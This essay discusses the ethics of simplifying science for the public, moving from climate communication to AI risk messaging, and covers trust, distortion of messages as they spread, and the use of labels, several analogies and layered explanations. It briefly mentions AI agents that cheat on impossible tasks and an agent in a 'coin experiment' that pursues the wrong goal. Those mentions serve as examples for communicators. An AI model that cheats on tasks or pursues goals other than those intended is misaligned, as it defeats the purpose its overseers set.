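Climate scientists had this argument before it arose over AI. In 1989 the climatologist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine that scientists are in a double bind. They owe the public the truth with all its qualifications, but to get coverage they have to offer frightening scenarios and simple, dramatic statements, and say little about their doubts. He said each of them must find a balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both." Critics misrepresented Schneider for years by quoting the passage without that last sentence, as proof that a leading scientist approved of exaggeration.

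The philosopher Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, goes further than Schneider. Using climate science as his example, he denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. He holds that these matter only as far as they help the public form true beliefs, and that openness sometimes hinders this. People who imagine that good scientists never quarrel or make messy judgement calls may reject a well-supported conclusion once they see how scientists reached it.

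There is evidence that openness can reduce trust. In two studies reported in *Individual Uncertainty and the Uncertainty of Science*, the more readers recognised that a finding was tentative, the less credible they thought it. According to *Lying increases trust in science*, transparency raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad, so a scientist who wanted only to be trusted would do best to lie. The article recommends teaching people that science is fallible, so that bad news no longer shocks them.

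Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, rejects John's position as paternalism. Moore (2018) compares it to the preference of 90% of doctors in a 1961 survey not to tell patients they had cancer. Some of the doctors feared patients would kill themselves, although they had no evidence for this. Moore argues from this case that experts' distrust of lay people is at least as important as lay people's distrust of experts. Williams-Jones (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy*, objects to treating trust as a means of getting people to comply, and argues that institutions owe the public transparency whether or not it makes them more popular.

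John's argument is strongest where experts have settled a question and the public only needs the answer. A person can learn from a sanitised account that the climate is warming, and the account is false only about how scientists behave in meetings. By the replacement test, it is a caricature on the question of warming and a myth on the question of how scientists behave. The argument gives institutions much less justification for hiding disagreement about AI risk, because experts haven't settled the central questions and their disagreement is among the main things the public needs to know.

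### Messages that change as they spread

A careful writer can still start a myth, because other people will retell the message. Convergence Analysis argues that ideas tend to become simpler, more striking and apparently more useful. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours once suggested that a minority of people should take well-paid jobs to give money away. Reporters liked the idea so much that the organisation became known mainly for it, which put off people who might have wanted its other advice. Much of the theory is speculation, as its proponents accept. But if each person who passes on a warning has a 70% chance of keeping its main qualification, only about 17% of versions will still contain it after five retellings.

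Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described in 2023 how a true message about AI can do harm when people absorb only part of it. Suppose you want to convince a friend that AI could be enormously powerful and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. You have to begin with the power, since the danger makes no sense without it, and the power is also easier to grasp. Your friend absorbs only that part, decides that the right people must build AI first, and joins the race to help them.

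So the part of the message that people are likely to remember and repeat has to be a caricature too, not just the full message. Karnofsky looked for messages that would still be useful in their crudest form, such as the claim that the world isn't ready for this technology. The finding that agents given impossible tasks may look for ways to cheat is another good candidate.

### Labels, several analogies and layers

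General warnings about simplification don't seem to achieve much. Half of the students in Salzmann and colleagues' experiment first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video about how easy summaries make people overconfident, but it had no detectable effect on their ratings. In an earlier study they review, labels marking a text as disputed by fact-checkers made readers more sceptical and keener to consult an expert, but easy texts remained more persuasive than difficult ones with or without the label.

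In the AI Impacts poll, counterarguments turned a slight upward movement into a large downward one, perhaps too large an effect. It isn't clear from the polls whether people weighed the objections or just noticed that there were some. One commenter proposed adding a reply to each counterargument, so that readers would have to consider what was said instead of counting sides.

A more specific label might work better than either. "This story is simplified" doesn't tell readers which part to ignore. A sentence after the paperclip story could do that by explaining that in reality nobody would have to order the AI to make paperclips, because it could acquire that aim in training. Physicists similarly learn not to take literally the gas whose molecules never collide. Nobody has yet tested such labels in the kind of experiment described above, though doing so would require only one more group of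 readers. The label also has to accompany the story, but the note explaining that 2027 was not the *AI 2027* team's median came seven months after the title.

Research on science teaching gives some support for using several analogies together. In 1983 the psychologists Dedre Gentner and Donald Gentner compared students who thought of electric current as flowing water with others who thought of it as a moving crowd. The first group did better on questions about combining batteries, and the second on questions about resistors, where it helps to picture people squeezing through gates. Rand Spiro and colleagues later found that medical students held on to mistakes they had picked up from a single analogy, and suggested giving them further analogies chosen to correct the first. For example, a muscle fibre pulls rather like a rowing crew, but the parts that act as oars don't move in time with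 each other.

A writer could use the paperclips to show that a clever machine might pursue a worthless goal, then use the soap film to show that training doesn't produce just any result. The writer should explain where each comparison stops applying, or readers may combine the two pictures, as Elgin warned. This won't always work. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied millions of news articles and social media posts and interviewed AI professionals. They note that a nuanced position is hard to promote when people fall back on a familiar frame. Someone who already thinks of AI as a tool, for example, may hear two analogies and retain only the one about tools.

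The remaining remedy is to explain the subject in layers, with a sentence for everybody, a page for those who want more, and then the full argument. Schneider himself came to recommend this, with short articles backed by longer ones and then by books. Yudkowsky and Soares do something similar by publishing answers to objections on their book's website. But most people stop at the first layer, and if it is easy to read they may feel they don't need the second, though in Salzmann and colleagues' study, students who saw the plain versions were no less inclined than the others to look up more. If one reader in twenty goes on to the full argument, a false first sentence misleads the other nineteen, however good the rest is. The first layer can leave things out, but it shouldn't say anything that the later layers have to correct.

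Writers can also borrow from Rozenblit and Keil and let readers discover for themselves what they don't understand. An article about the coin experiment could stop after the agent runs to the empty corner and ask what the researchers should change to prevent this. A reader who can't answer has a reason to keep reading.
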